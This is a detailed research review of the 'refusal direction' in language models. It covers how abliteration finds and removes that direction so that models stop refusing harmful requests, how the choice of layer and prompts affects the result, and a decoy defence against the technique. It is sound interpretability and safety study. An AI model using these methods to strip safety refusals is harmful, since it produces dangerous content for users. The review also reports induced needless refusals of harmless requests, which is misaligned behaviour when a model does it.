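| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% | −2 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% | −5 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% | −1 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% | −1 |

The rule selected the last token in 9 of the 13 models, including all four Qwen models, and position −5 for both Llama-3 models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same positions for newer models in these families, measuring at the last token for Qwen3-8B and at position −5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The match may be because chat templates tend to stay the same within a family, or because later researchers copied the convention.

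For Qwen 72B, the selected layer is only two layers before the cutoff at layer 64. A later layer might have had an even lower bypass score, so the choice of 80% could have affected which direction was selected. Arditi and colleagues give a reason for having a cutoff, but it does not explain why they chose 80% rather than 70% or 90%.

The direction selected for Llama-3 70B barely passed the induction requirement, with a score of 0.126. That score means a 53% chance that the reply to a harmless prompt starts with a refusal token, compared with 99.95% for the smaller Llama-3. A threshold of 0.2 instead of 0 would have ruled out this direction and required a different one. By the selection metric, the claim that one direction both removes and induces refusal holds only narrowly for this model, so the 13 models are not equally strong confirmations.

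### Removing and adding the direction

The researchers then tested the chosen direction on full replies of up to 512 tokens. To test removal, they ran each model with and without directional ablation on 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, which covers ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. They scored the replies in two ways. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labels as safe.

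Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusal rates in every model family, and the models produced unsafe replies. For Llama-3 8B, the refusal score fell from 95% to 1% and the safety score from 97% to 15%.

Both scores are needed because phrase matching alone can't distinguish a helpful reply from nonsense. As Arditi pointed out in the forum discussion, a model that only repeated one word would have a refusal score of 0, but the classifier would label its output safe. Llama-3 8B's low safety score shows that it was producing content the classifier labelled harmful. The drop in refusals still overstates the rise in harmful help, because at least 14% of the model's replies contained no refusal phrase but were labelled safe (15% were safe and only 1% contained such a phrase). These may be evasive or confused answers,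 or mild answers to prompts that were not very dangerous.

For the other test, the researchers applied activation addition on 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The models refused requests they would normally answer. In an example from the forum post, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical. When asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification could be harmful and addictive.

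This second result was less surprising than the first. Zou and colleagues had already found in 2023 that adding a harmfulness direction raised refusal of harmless prompts in Vicuna 13B by 8 percentage points, and the forum post describes the induction result as implied by earlier work. Removing refusal had been harder. Nanda recalled in the discussion that the team struggled to bypass refusal by subtracting a fixed vector and succeeded only with ablation. Subtracting a fixed vector removes the same amount from every activation, however much of the direction it contains, while ablation removes each activation's actual component along the direction.

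The paper's induction test is less independent than it looks, because the selection rule had already discarded every candidate direction that failed to induce refusal on the validation prompts. The test on new prompts shows that the effect generalises, but the experimenters had searched for a direction with this property. The forum post avoids this problem because the team chose the direction only for its ability to remove refusal. They then added it on 128 harmless prompts and found that it also induced refusal. If removing the direction had stopped refusals only by disturbing something fragile, there would be no reason to expect adding it to induce them.

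Arditi acknowledged that adding a vector at every position, including the tokens the model is writing, is a strong intervention, but he expected that adding it at only some positions would give similar results. In earlier work on Llama-2 7B, he and his collaborators had induced refusal by changing the output of six attention heads at one token position.

Arditi and colleagues also tested the weight-edited models on HarmBench and compared them with the originals on capability benchmarks and with fine-tuned models.

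### Can the edited model still write a refusal?

Arditi and colleagues restricted the layers to avoid a direction that only blocks certain words, but this doesn't prove that the chosen direction is free of that effect. They therefore asked a weight-edited model to repeat a typical refusal sentence, and it did. The model could still write the words, although it no longer used them to turn down harmful requests.

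This is good evidence that the edit did not completely block refusal phrases, since a model unable to write "I cannot" would have failed the test. The test could have missed a milder effect, because asking the model to repeat a sentence strongly favours the exact words and might outweigh a small reduction in their scores. The safety scores help here because, if the edit had only blocked the usual openings, the model could have declined in other words, and the classifier would have labelled those replies safe. It labelled most of Llama-3 8B's replies unsafe.

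### A jailbreak that suppresses the same direction

The team also looked at whether the direction changes when a model stops refusing for a different reason. They took a jailbreak suffix, found by automated search, that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests. They then measured how strongly the activations at the post-instruction tokens pointed along the refusal direction.

The component along the direction was large when the prompt contained only the harmful request, and adding the suffix greatly reduced it. A random suffix of the same length had much less effect, so the added length alone does not explain the reduction. The component did not change at the tokens of the request, because they come before the suffix.

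The finding connects the direction to refusal without editing the model. The evidence is narrow, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, because it covers only one model and one suffix. The finding also doesn't establish that the suffix works by lowering this component, since the suffix could affect both the component and refusal through another mechanism.

### The direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction exists before chat training, when a model learns most of its refusal behaviour. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through base models and compared the activations with the refusal direction from the corresponding chat model. Activations for harmful prompts already aligned with that direction more than activations for harmless prompts did. The researchers suggest that chat training connects this existing representation to refusal rather than creating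 it from nothing.

This comparison alone shows only a correlation, since the base model may represent harm along that direction without using it to refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a forum post from September 2024, reported that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. It also intervened on a base model, using the direction from the chat model both to induce and to bypass refusal. It concluded that chat training in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B strengthens a refusal mechanism the base model already has.

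"Base model" may be a misleading name for these two, however. Since late 2022, text on the web has included many ChatGPT replies, some of them refusals. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* adds that neither Gemma 2 nor Qwen 1.5 learned from unfiltered web text. Pre-training on assistant-style text may therefore explain part of the result, although the post itself reports contrary evidence from LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT's release. The direction in a newer base model is weak evidence that pre-training on ordinary human writing would produce one.

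### What the direction represents and how well the method finds it

The interventions show that this one component causally influences refusal, since changing it changed whether the models refused. They don't show what it represents, because harm and refusal almost always occur together in the training prompts. When Gemma called a book list unethical, adding the vector may have made the model treat the request as harmful, or it may have started a refusal that the model then justified in its usual way.

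According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction from the instruction tokens and a refusal direction from the post-instruction tokens, and found that they have different causal effects. A jailbreak can suppress a model's refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues also used post-instruction tokens, so this finding supports calling what they measured a "refusal direction", but it doesn't rule out that some of their 13 directions also represent harmfulness.

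The forum post also reports a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations of harmful and harmless prompts vary most. In the middle and late layers of Gemma 7B, this direction separated the two groups, and beyond a certain layer it coincided with the difference-in-means direction. The post presents this as strong evidence that refusal occupies one dimension, but it is weaker than that because any large difference between two groups of prompts will dominate such an analysis, whatever causes it.

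The selection rule picks one direction per model and does not test whether the next-best candidates point elsewhere and work nearly as well. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used optimisation instead of averages and found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorted refusals into 11 categories, such as safety refusals and statements that the model cannot do a task, and obtained a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but ablation left other components of refusal in place. The 2024 experiment compared only harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could not have revealed these differences.

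Arditi and colleagues present their paper more as an existence proof than as a study of the best way to extract the direction. They expect that their method, which relies on several rules of thumb, is not optimal, and they caution that the result may not hold for larger or future models. Nanda later wrote that he had not expected the paper to have much impact, because he thought it was already widely accepted that models represent most concepts as single directions. The averages and the weight edit are simple, and most of the choices that could have been made differently concern the prompts, the layer and the token position.

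## Experiments that change the harmful and harmless prompts

The harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in subject matter and wording as well as in whether the model refuses them. The difference-in-means direction therefore mixes these differences with refusal, and ablation removes the component along that mixed direction.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents topic and the second represents refusal, and the average activation is (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones. The direction is then r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). Ablation turns a typical harmful activation, (4, 3), into (0, 0), as intended. A harmful prompt on an unusual topic, (0, 3), becomes (−1.44, 1.92) and keeps 64% of its refusal component. A harmless prompt that shares the harmful set's topic, perhaps one about network security, goes from (4, 0) to (1.44, −1.92), although it had no refusal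 component to remove. A direction that mixes topic and refusal can therefore work very well on prompts like those it came from, work less well on others, and alter the answers to harmless questions on the same topics.

Research on political censorship provides some evidence of this kind of damage. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, took the mean difference between prompts on subjects politically sensitive in China and control prompts on other subjects, and ablated it in four open models. Three of them answered without confusing one event with another. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but 39% of its 96 replies described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times the component, where 1 is complete removal. This strength may have contributed to the damage, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ablating a safety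 refusal direction in the same model produced no wrong events.

The harmful prompts also determine which kind of refusal the experimenter measures. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

### Averages or a trained classifier

The weight vector of a linear classifier trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones can also serve as the direction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) cites work by Winninger and colleagues in which this direction often had higher precision than the difference-in-means. But a classifier can separate its training prompts almost regardless of what they contain. Frank trained classifiers on 48 prompts, each represented by 4,096 numbers, and they separated the two sets perfectly. They did the same for prompts about food and technology, and even after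 he shuffled the labels at random. On prompts held out of training, accuracy was about 50% with the shuffled labels and 73% to 100% with the true ones.

In a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Nora Belrose argues on theoretical grounds for using averages. Belrose considers a model that detects a concept by computing a linear score from its activations, βᵀx + α, which the experimenter does not know. The experimenter's labels may also be slightly wrong, for instance because they mark harm while the model's score measures something that is only correlated with harm. Belrose assumes only that the score predicts the labels better than any constant guess.

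Therefore, β has a positive dot product with the difference-in-means. Otherwise, the model's average score would be no higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and under the usual loss functions such a score cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant score. The difference-in-means is also the safest direction to push along. Any other direction has a part perpendicular to it, and the assumption does not limit β along that part, so β could point strongly the opposite way.

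Take the difference r = (3, 4) from the earlier example, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that a classifier gives the direction (1, 0). A model whose β is proportional to (−1, 1) satisfies the assumption, because −3 + 4 is positive. Adding one unit along the classifier's direction changes the score by −1, the opposite of what the experimenter wants, while adding one unit along r̂ changes it by +0.2.

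The argument guarantees the sign of the effect but constrains its size little. A classifier whose direction was close to β would do much better than 0.2. The argument also assumes that the model reads the concept linearly and that the experimenter knows the true averages, which a small sample only approximates.

Belrose's theorem is about adding a vector, whereas abliteration removes one. A follow-up EleutherAI post derives a similar result for erasure. In their work on LEACE, an erasure method, Belrose and colleagues had also shown that neutralising the difference-in-means direction is necessary and sufficient to remove all linearly available information about a concept with two values. So one direction is enough in principle at a given layer, even though a classifier might find many.

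*Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) compares the difference-in-means direction with those found by iterative null-space projection (INLP). INLP trains a classifier, removes its direction from the activations, trains another on what remains, and repeats. The first INLP direction was close to the difference-in-means direction, and adding either one to the activations worked about equally well in most models. Projecting out the INLP directions also suppressed refusal. Flipping the activations to the opposite side often damaged the models. It sharply raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) in Gemma and Qwen and made Gemma repeat itself.

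When Rocchetti and Ferrara kept only the leading INLP directions, they retained most of the effect, and perplexity stayed near its original level. This fits the theory, since each later classifier learns whatever still separates the two sets, which in contrast sets like these could easily be topic or phrasing.

### How many prompts the average needs

Suppose the true difference has length D and single prompts lie at a typical distance s from their set's average. With n prompts in each set, the error in the estimated difference has a length of roughly s√(2/n). In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to the true difference, so the squared cosine between the estimated and the true direction is about

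D² / (D² + 2s²/n)

This is also the share of the true component that ablating the estimated direction removes. The following values assume that s is twice D.

| Prompts per set | Cosine with the true direction | Share of the component removed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 32 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 128 | 0.97 | 94% |
| 512 | 0.99 | 98% |

A real model will have a different ratio of s to D, but the returns diminish in the same way, so a small set of prompts could plausibly be enough to remove refusal. In their forum post, Arditi and colleagues used 512 prompts of each kind and said that 32 also gave good results, but they published no figures for that comparison.

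Comparing two directions requires more care. Frank first estimated a safety refusal direction from 8 pairs of prompts and measured its cosine with the political direction. In Yi-1.5-9B the cosine was 0.83, which suggested that the model handled safety and political content together. With 120 pairs it fell to 0.06. In GLM-4-9B the cosine at layer 6 instead rose from −0.11 to 0.93. Frank calls the early results noise and recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

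Small-sample noise does not fully explain these reversals. When Frank recalculated the cosine on random subsets of the larger collection, the 95% interval for Yi with 8 pairs was only 0.10 wide, far too narrow to explain a drop from 0.83 to 0.06. The original 8 pairs covered cybersecurity, violence and social engineering, and were probably unrepresentative of the wider set. Adding prompts reduces random error but does not correct for a collection that covers the wrong range. The prompts used to compute the political direction also mattered. When Frank replaced them with a broader collection, GLM's cosine fell from 0.93 to 0.16.

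Whether the software runs prompts together or one at a time has a smaller effect. To process several prompts at once, it pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, which can shift positions and disturb the activations at the last token. A replication on the forum LessWrong compared the two methods on Qwen-1.8B-Chat. The directions they produced had a cosine above 0.95 at almost every layer, with a small dip around layers 7 to 10. Running prompts one at a time gave slightly but consistently better scores for compliance and coherence. By the squared-cosine rule, ablating one of two directions with a cosine of 0.95 removes about 90% of the component along the other, so the improvement should be small.

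### Matching the topics of the two sets

Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject is meant to keep differences in topic out of the refusal direction. The LessWrong replication tried this and found little change. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, by V. Petrov, reports that matching made the method fail altogether.

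| | LessWrong replication | Petrov |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen-1.8B-Chat | Qwen 3.5 2B |
| Matched prompts | 1,000 harmful and safe prompts, written by a language model | 481 harmful prompts in nine categories, with hand-written harmless counterparts |
| Unmatched harmless prompts | General prompts | 400 from an Alpaca-based set |
| Directions | One mean difference per layer | Seven (unmatched) or nine (matched) per layer |
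| Main test | A language model scored replies, usually to 100 harmful prompts | Refusals on 10 harmful prompts, editing one layer at a time |
| Unmatched result | Similar to matched | No refusals with the best setting on six layers |
| Matched result | About 91% compliance at the best layer | Never fewer than 9 refusals |

With only ten test prompts, zero refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 26%. But chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between zero and nine refusals, which recurred across layers and strengths, so the disagreement must come from the models, the prompts or the procedure.

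Petrov's explanation, that the vector is too short for the edit to have a noticeable effect, cannot be right for the standard edit, because the formula W − r̂r̂ᵀW uses a vector of length one. Subtracting two activations on the same topic cancels the topic and leaves a difference about ten times shorter, but scaling it to length one removes the effect of its size. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) give the same r̂ and the same edited matrix.

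The length of r would matter if the software skipped the normalisation and subtracted rrᵀW. Because r appears twice, a vector ten times shorter would produce an edit a hundred times weaker. With r = (0.3, 0.4), the edit would remove only a quarter of the component along r. Petrov does not state whether the directions had unit length. If they did not, the experiment compared a strong edit with a weak one, and the failure shows little about matched prompts.

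In a second matched experiment, Petrov used singular value decomposition, a standard way of ordering the directions in a matrix by strength, to convert the nine directions into perpendicular ones. The model still refused all ten prompts. Petrov suggests that applying the same strength to all nine directions diluted the important one, but this would happen only if the software divided a fixed strength among them. The decomposition normally produces vectors of unit length, and removing eight more perpendicular directions does not reduce how much the edit removes along the first.

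Petrov also compared the directions with activation differences from 18 additional prompt pairs, each with one refused and one answered prompt on the same topic. The perpendicular matched directions captured 60.2% of the refusal signal on average, and the unmatched ones 68.9%. At layer 9 the figures were 80.4% and 85.8%. With matched directions that close to the refusal signal, a full-strength edit should have had some effect, so the lack of one again points to a problem with scale. The results also weaken the paper's claim that matching gave purer directions, because the unmatched ones were closer to the refusal signal.

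Sampling error is another possible cause. Removing the topic makes D smaller, and if individual prompts stayed just as scattered around their average, estimating a difference ten times shorter with the same accuracy would take a hundred times as many prompts. Matching probably reduces the scatter too, but Petrov calculated a separate average for each category, so each average used only some of the prompts. The models' architectures also differ. About three-quarters of the layers in Qwen 3.5 2B use a form of attention that compresses earlier tokens into a running state, while none of the layers in Qwen-1.8B do.

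The LessWrong replication is also less conclusive than it seems, because it gives no separate figures for its comparison of matched and unmatched prompts and describes it only as similar to the padding comparison. With matched pairs, one direction produced about 96% compliance in Qwen3-1.7B, 90% in Gemma 2B and 80% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 21% in Llama-3.2-1B and 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. The post attributes the low scores to refusal being spread over several directions, but without an unmatched comparison for those two models, the prompts could also be the cause. The high scores do show that matched prompts can produce a working direction.

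Using unmatched prompts seems to have done little harm in Petrov's experiment. On three layers, the edit eliminated refusals at half strength with a KL divergence of about 0.005 or less on harmless prompts, so any topic content in the directions did not noticeably disturb ordinary answers. However, a classifier assigned the 400 harmless prompts to harmful categories 859 times, an average of more than twice per prompt, which suggests that the two sets overlapped somewhat in topic but also that the classifier was very permissive.

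### The chat template

In the standard difference-in-means, the harmful and harmless prompts use the same chat template, so the template's constant effect cancels. But when researchers compare a chat model with its base model to find out what safety training changed, they usually give the chat model formatted prompts and the base model plain text, which mixes the effect of training with that of formatting.

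Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, separated the two in three pairs of base and chat models. He recorded the last-token activations for 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions and subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's. He then found the direction that accounted for most of the resulting matrix and compared it with the standard refusal direction. In a second version, he gave both models the same template. In a third, called difference-in-differences, he also subtracted the average change on the harmless questions. The table gives the average cosine with the standard direction across layers.

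| Model | Different formatting | Same template | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Using the same template for harmful and harmless prompts barely changed the cosines. Training still shifts the activations for both in many of the same ways, and this shared shift dominates the matrix. Subtracting the change for harmless prompts from the change for harmful prompts removes the shared shift.

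Some of the agreement in the last column follows from the algebra. Write H and B for averages over harmful and harmless prompts. The average of the difference-in-differences matrix is

(H_chat − H_base) − (B_chat − B_base) = (H_chat − B_chat) − (H_base − B_base)

The first bracket on the right is the standard refusal direction before normalisation, and the second is the same difference in the base model. A high cosine is therefore partly due to the term the two methods share, so it does not independently confirm that the standard direction represents refusal. A lower value, as in Qwen, could mean that the base model already separated the two kinds of prompt strongly, or that no single direction dominates the matrix, though Qwen's cosine reached 0.80 at its best layer.

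Nakamura also tested whether removing directions changed behaviour, but used directions from the same-template matrix, so the test does not show what removing the difference-in-differences direction would do. Removing the top three directions across a band of middle layers lowered refusal from 97% to 80% in Llama, from 99% to 0% in Gemma and from 96% to 54% in Qwen. Removing random directions had almost no effect. In Gemma, removing the top direction alone was enough, even though its average cosine with the standard direction was only 0.39. Similarity to the standard direction is therefore a poor predictor of causal effect. The Gemma result warrants some caution, because Nakamura identified refusals by keyword and checked only the Llama results against a language-model judge.

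### The harmless average and large coordinates

To allow for a harmless average that is not zero along r̂, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* proposes measuring activations from that average. If m is the harmless average, the corrected operation is

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀm + αr

The first subtraction is ordinary ablation. The next term restores the average harmless component, and α sets how much of the difference r to add. In the earlier example with averages (1, 1) and (4, 5), the harmless component is 1.4 and the harmful one is 6.4. Ordinary ablation sets both to 0. The corrected formula gives 1.4 when α = 0 and 6.4 when α = 1, whatever the prompt. The paper's title refers to the formula being an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant.

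The correction matters most when the harmless component is large compared with the gap between the two groups. Plain ablation made the recurrent model Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produce nonsense, and it changed that model's activations far more than it changed Llama 2's. With the correction, the recurrent model wrote coherent text. The paper tested ten models, applying the correction at one layer near the middle, chosen by looking at the results.

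The estimate has other flaws besides the offset. In Llama 3 8B, the formula controlled refusal best at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, slightly outside the range where the theory predicts complete control. Replacing the ablation step with LEACE, a more thorough form of erasure, did not improve the results and often made them worse. *MidSteer* gives these methods a common mathematical basis by proving that standard steering for concept erasure is a special case of optimal affine erasure. This determines how to erase a labelled concept, but the labels still come from the prompts.

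Orthogonalising the write matrices alone does not reproduce the correction, because an orthogonalised matrix can remove a component but cannot add the same constant for every input.

*Projected Abliteration*, a post on Hugging Face, changes the refusal direction r instead of the prompts. It subtracts the part of r parallel to the harmless average m and keeps the perpendicular part. Removing this new direction from the model leaves m unchanged, because m has no component along it. The new direction can differ greatly from r, though. With m = (1, 1) and r = (3, 4), the parallel part is (3.5, 3.5) and the perpendicular part is (−0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of only 0.14 with r.

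Whether this helps depends on what the parallel part contains. *Projected Abliteration* offers three interpretations: an irrelevant difference in how the model represents helpfulness, a change in helpfulness that refusal actually requires, or statistical noise. If the second is right, the projection would discard some of the refusal signal. There is little evidence on this variant, which is documented mainly in blog posts, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. Frank tried something related, removing from the political direction the parts that aligned with abilities such as maths and coding. In DeepSeek-R1, the only model in which he compared the cleaned and original directions at every layer, both gave identical refusal rates.

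A single coordinate can create a very large offset. Transformers often have a few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest. Suppose one of these coordinates and the refusal component average (1,000, 0) on harmless prompts and (1,005, 1) on harmful ones. Then r = (5, 1), and r̂ has a component of 0.98 along the large coordinate. Ablation moves both averages to about (38, −192), which removes the difference between the groups. But it also shrinks the large coordinate from about 1,000 to 38 and pushes the refusal component nearly 200 units below its normal range.

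Large coordinates can also distort comparisons between directions. Two vectors dominated by the same coordinate have a cosine close to 1 even if all their other coordinates differ. Arditi and colleagues did not look for large coordinates, but their limit on the KL score would probably exclude a direction that caused so much disruption.

### Decoy directions

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that uses the same weakness. It alters a model so that harmful and harmless prompts differ strongly along directions that have little to do with refusal. The defender keeps the original weights fixed and finds these decoy directions by gradient descent, making each decoy perpendicular to the refusal direction and the other decoys at its layer after every step. This is meant to leave the refusal computation intact while making anyone who compares the two sets of prompts measure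 mostly decoys.

The paper analyses an attacker who arranges the activation differences in a matrix and removes its k strongest directions. It measures their overlap with the refusal direction on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a shared direction). The overlap is at most the strength of the refusal signal in the matrix divided by the strength of the weakest direction removed. If those strengths are 1 and 5, the overlap is at most 0.2. Stronger decoys increase the denominator and lower the limit, even though the refusal signal has not changed.

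*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which the defence reduced the success rate of Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, from 88.7% to 18%. The test covers only one attack on one model, and the defence needs to be fitted to each model family. One way of inserting the decoys worked better on Yi, Llama-3 and GLM-4, and another worked better on Gemma-2, Qwen3 and Mistral.

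In a model with decoys, refusal may still depend on one direction that the contrast between the prompts no longer reveals. If such a model keeps refusing after the difference-in-means is removed, that may not mean its refusal occupies several directions, as researchers often conclude when abliteration fails.

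## Experiments that change the layer and token position

The residual stream changes across layers and tokens, so the difference-in-means for the same two sets of prompts gives a different direction at each combination of layer and token position. In the 2024 experiment, the selected layers were between a quarter and four-fifths of the way through the model, and the selected token was usually the last one before the reply. Later experiments help explain this pattern and show where it does not hold.

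### What each token position can contain

Attention can't use later tokens, so halfway through a request the model can't yet represent a harmful ending. At the last word, the model has processed the whole request, but nothing has marked the end of the user's message. The template tokens mark that end, and the model has not yet written anything at that point. Once the reply begins, the activations also depend on the model's own words. After an opening such as "I cannot", the difference between the harmful and harmless sets would largely reflect how refusals are worded.

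The model also computes the first word of its reply from the vector at the last template token, so the information that determines whether the reply starts with "Sure" or "I" must reach that position by the final layer. It doesn't have to reach the position of the request's last word, because a fixed template token always follows that word.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared these two positions in chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Deleting the template tokens after the request reduced refusal of AdvBench prompts from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. The template tokens therefore contribute to refusal, but the models still refused most harmful requests without them. Deleting the tokens also gives the model an unfamiliar format, which could itself weaken refusal.

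### Harmfulness and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary prompts can't show which of the two properties a position represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected exceptions: harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At each layer they compared the activation h of each exception with two averages:

s = cos(h, average of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless requests)

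A positive s means that the exception is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, the accepted harmful requests mostly had a positive s and the refused harmless requests mostly had a negative s, so activations there grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama-3 and Qwen2 the grouping by refusal appeared in early layers, but in Llama-2 it appeared only in later layers.

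Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last template token, and found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama-2. They tested whether each direction causes refusal by adding it to harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of these requests at its best layer, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100% at its best layer. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

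The harmfulness direction and the refusal direction can both cause refusal, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", as though the requests had become more harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly", whereas "No" should have become more likely if subtraction had made the requests seem safer.

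The refusal direction therefore seems to affect mainly whether the model replies negatively or affirmatively. It could still contain a small harmfulness component, because a strong push towards "Certainly" or "No" would hide a weak effect on the model's judgement of harmfulness.

If this separation holds generally, a model edited with a direction from the template tokens may answer a request while still representing it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues saw this outcome after a different attack, fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples of compliance. The models began to accept harmful requests, but the measure of harmfulness at the last token of the request barely changed.

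They also found that harmfulness directions varied between kinds of risk, while refusal directions stayed similar. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found distinct refusal directions, but it compared reasons for refusing, such as safety and inability to do a task, rather than kinds of risk. Its directions for safety and content-policy refusals were closer to each other than to those for inability or unclear requests.

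### Why middle layers usually work best

A template token has the same embedding in every prompt, so the difference-in-means at that token is exactly zero before the first layer. Attention then brings in information about the request over several layers, so very early layers have done little to combine the words into a judgement about it. In the last layers, few modules remain that could act on a refusal signal. A useful direction therefore has to come from a layer that already represents refusal and has enough layers after it to use that representation.

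Four sets of results for Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers point to a similar range.

| Source | Model | What the researchers measured | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Removing and inducing refusal | 12 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Inducing refusal | 11 |
| LessWrong replication | Llama-3.1-8B | Removing refusal | About 8 to 11 |
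| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | Llama-3.1-8B | Activations' cosine with the refusal direction | 11 |

The agreement suggests that the range is a property of these models and does not depend on one selection rule. But the two models are closely related, and the studies used some of the same public prompts. The layers are also closer to one-third of the way through the model than to the middle. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports a peak at layer 16, but treats its Qwen results as only suggestive because the model refused few of the test items.

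The LessWrong replication removed each layer's direction in turn in several small models. In Qwen-1.8B-Chat, compliance peaked at about 90% with the direction from layer 15, the layer Arditi and colleagues had selected for this model. The peak was about 80% in Llama-3.1-8B but only about 21% in Llama-3.2-1B, where layer 9 of 16 gave the best result. The best layer can therefore still work poorly, even when it is near the middle of the model.

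These percentages are average scores from a language-model judge, which gave each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 for compliance. An average of 21% could mean that 21 of 100 replies complied fully or that 42 complied partly. When the replication used 500 prompts instead of 100, the best score for Llama-3.2-1B rose to about 25%, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of prompts matters. Neither partial compliance nor the choice of prompts could explain the gap between 21% and 90%. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the sweep doesn't show which pattern larger models follow.

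*Refusal Steering* (2025) reports a much later peak. In Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a 48-layer reasoning model, the projection of activations onto a steering direction correlated most strongly with refusal at layer 42 (correlation 0.835). The 2024 selection rule would have excluded this layer because it ignored the last fifth of the network. *Refusal Steering* concludes that refusal operates mainly in the upper layers, but the correlation does not establish this. A late layer can predict the reply well simply because the model has nearly finished computing it, even if earlier layers determined whether the model would refuse. The prompts also concerned politically and otherwise sensitive topics, which may involve a different kind of refusal.

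*Refusal Steering* also infers from the many substantial coordinates of its steering vector that refusal occupies many dimensions. But a single direction can have substantial values in every coordinate, as (0.6, 0.8) does in two dimensions. Testing whether refusal needs several directions requires removing one and checking whether refusal persists.

### Why similar directions do not locate the decision

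The LessWrong replication also measured the cosine similarity between the directions from every pair of layers. In Qwen-1.8B-Chat, the directions differed in early layers and became similar from about layer 14 onwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were similar across a large block of middle and late layers, but those from around layers 8 to 11 removed refusal best. The replication's author had expected the late layers to determine whether the model refuses, and took this as a sign that earlier layers do so and later layers mostly pass the result on.

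The residual stream would produce such a block of similar directions even if the later layers played no part in refusal. Each module adds to the stream, so a difference that appears at layer 10 remains at layer 30 unless something cancels it. Suppose the difference-in-means is (3, 4) at layer 10 and later layers add (1, 0), giving (4, 4). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.99. This shows that the difference persisted, but not which layers read it or turned it into a refusal.

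The sweep changes the layer the direction comes from, but then removes that direction throughout the model. A good result at layer 10 therefore means that layer 10 is a good place to estimate the direction, not that the decision to refuse happens there. To find out where the model uses the direction, an experimenter would have to keep it fixed and vary the layers where they ablate it. Siu and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their work does not identify the layers that directly cause refusal in the output.

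When directions differ between layers, ablating a single one can leave most of the refusal signal intact a few layers away, even if each layer uses only one direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, directions from nearby layers were similar, but they differed more as the distance between layers grew. If the direction turned by 25 degrees in the same plane at every layer, neighbouring directions would have a cosine of 0.91, and ablating one would remove 82% of the component along the other. Directions three layers apart would have a cosine of 0.26, and ablating one would remove only 7% of the component along the other.

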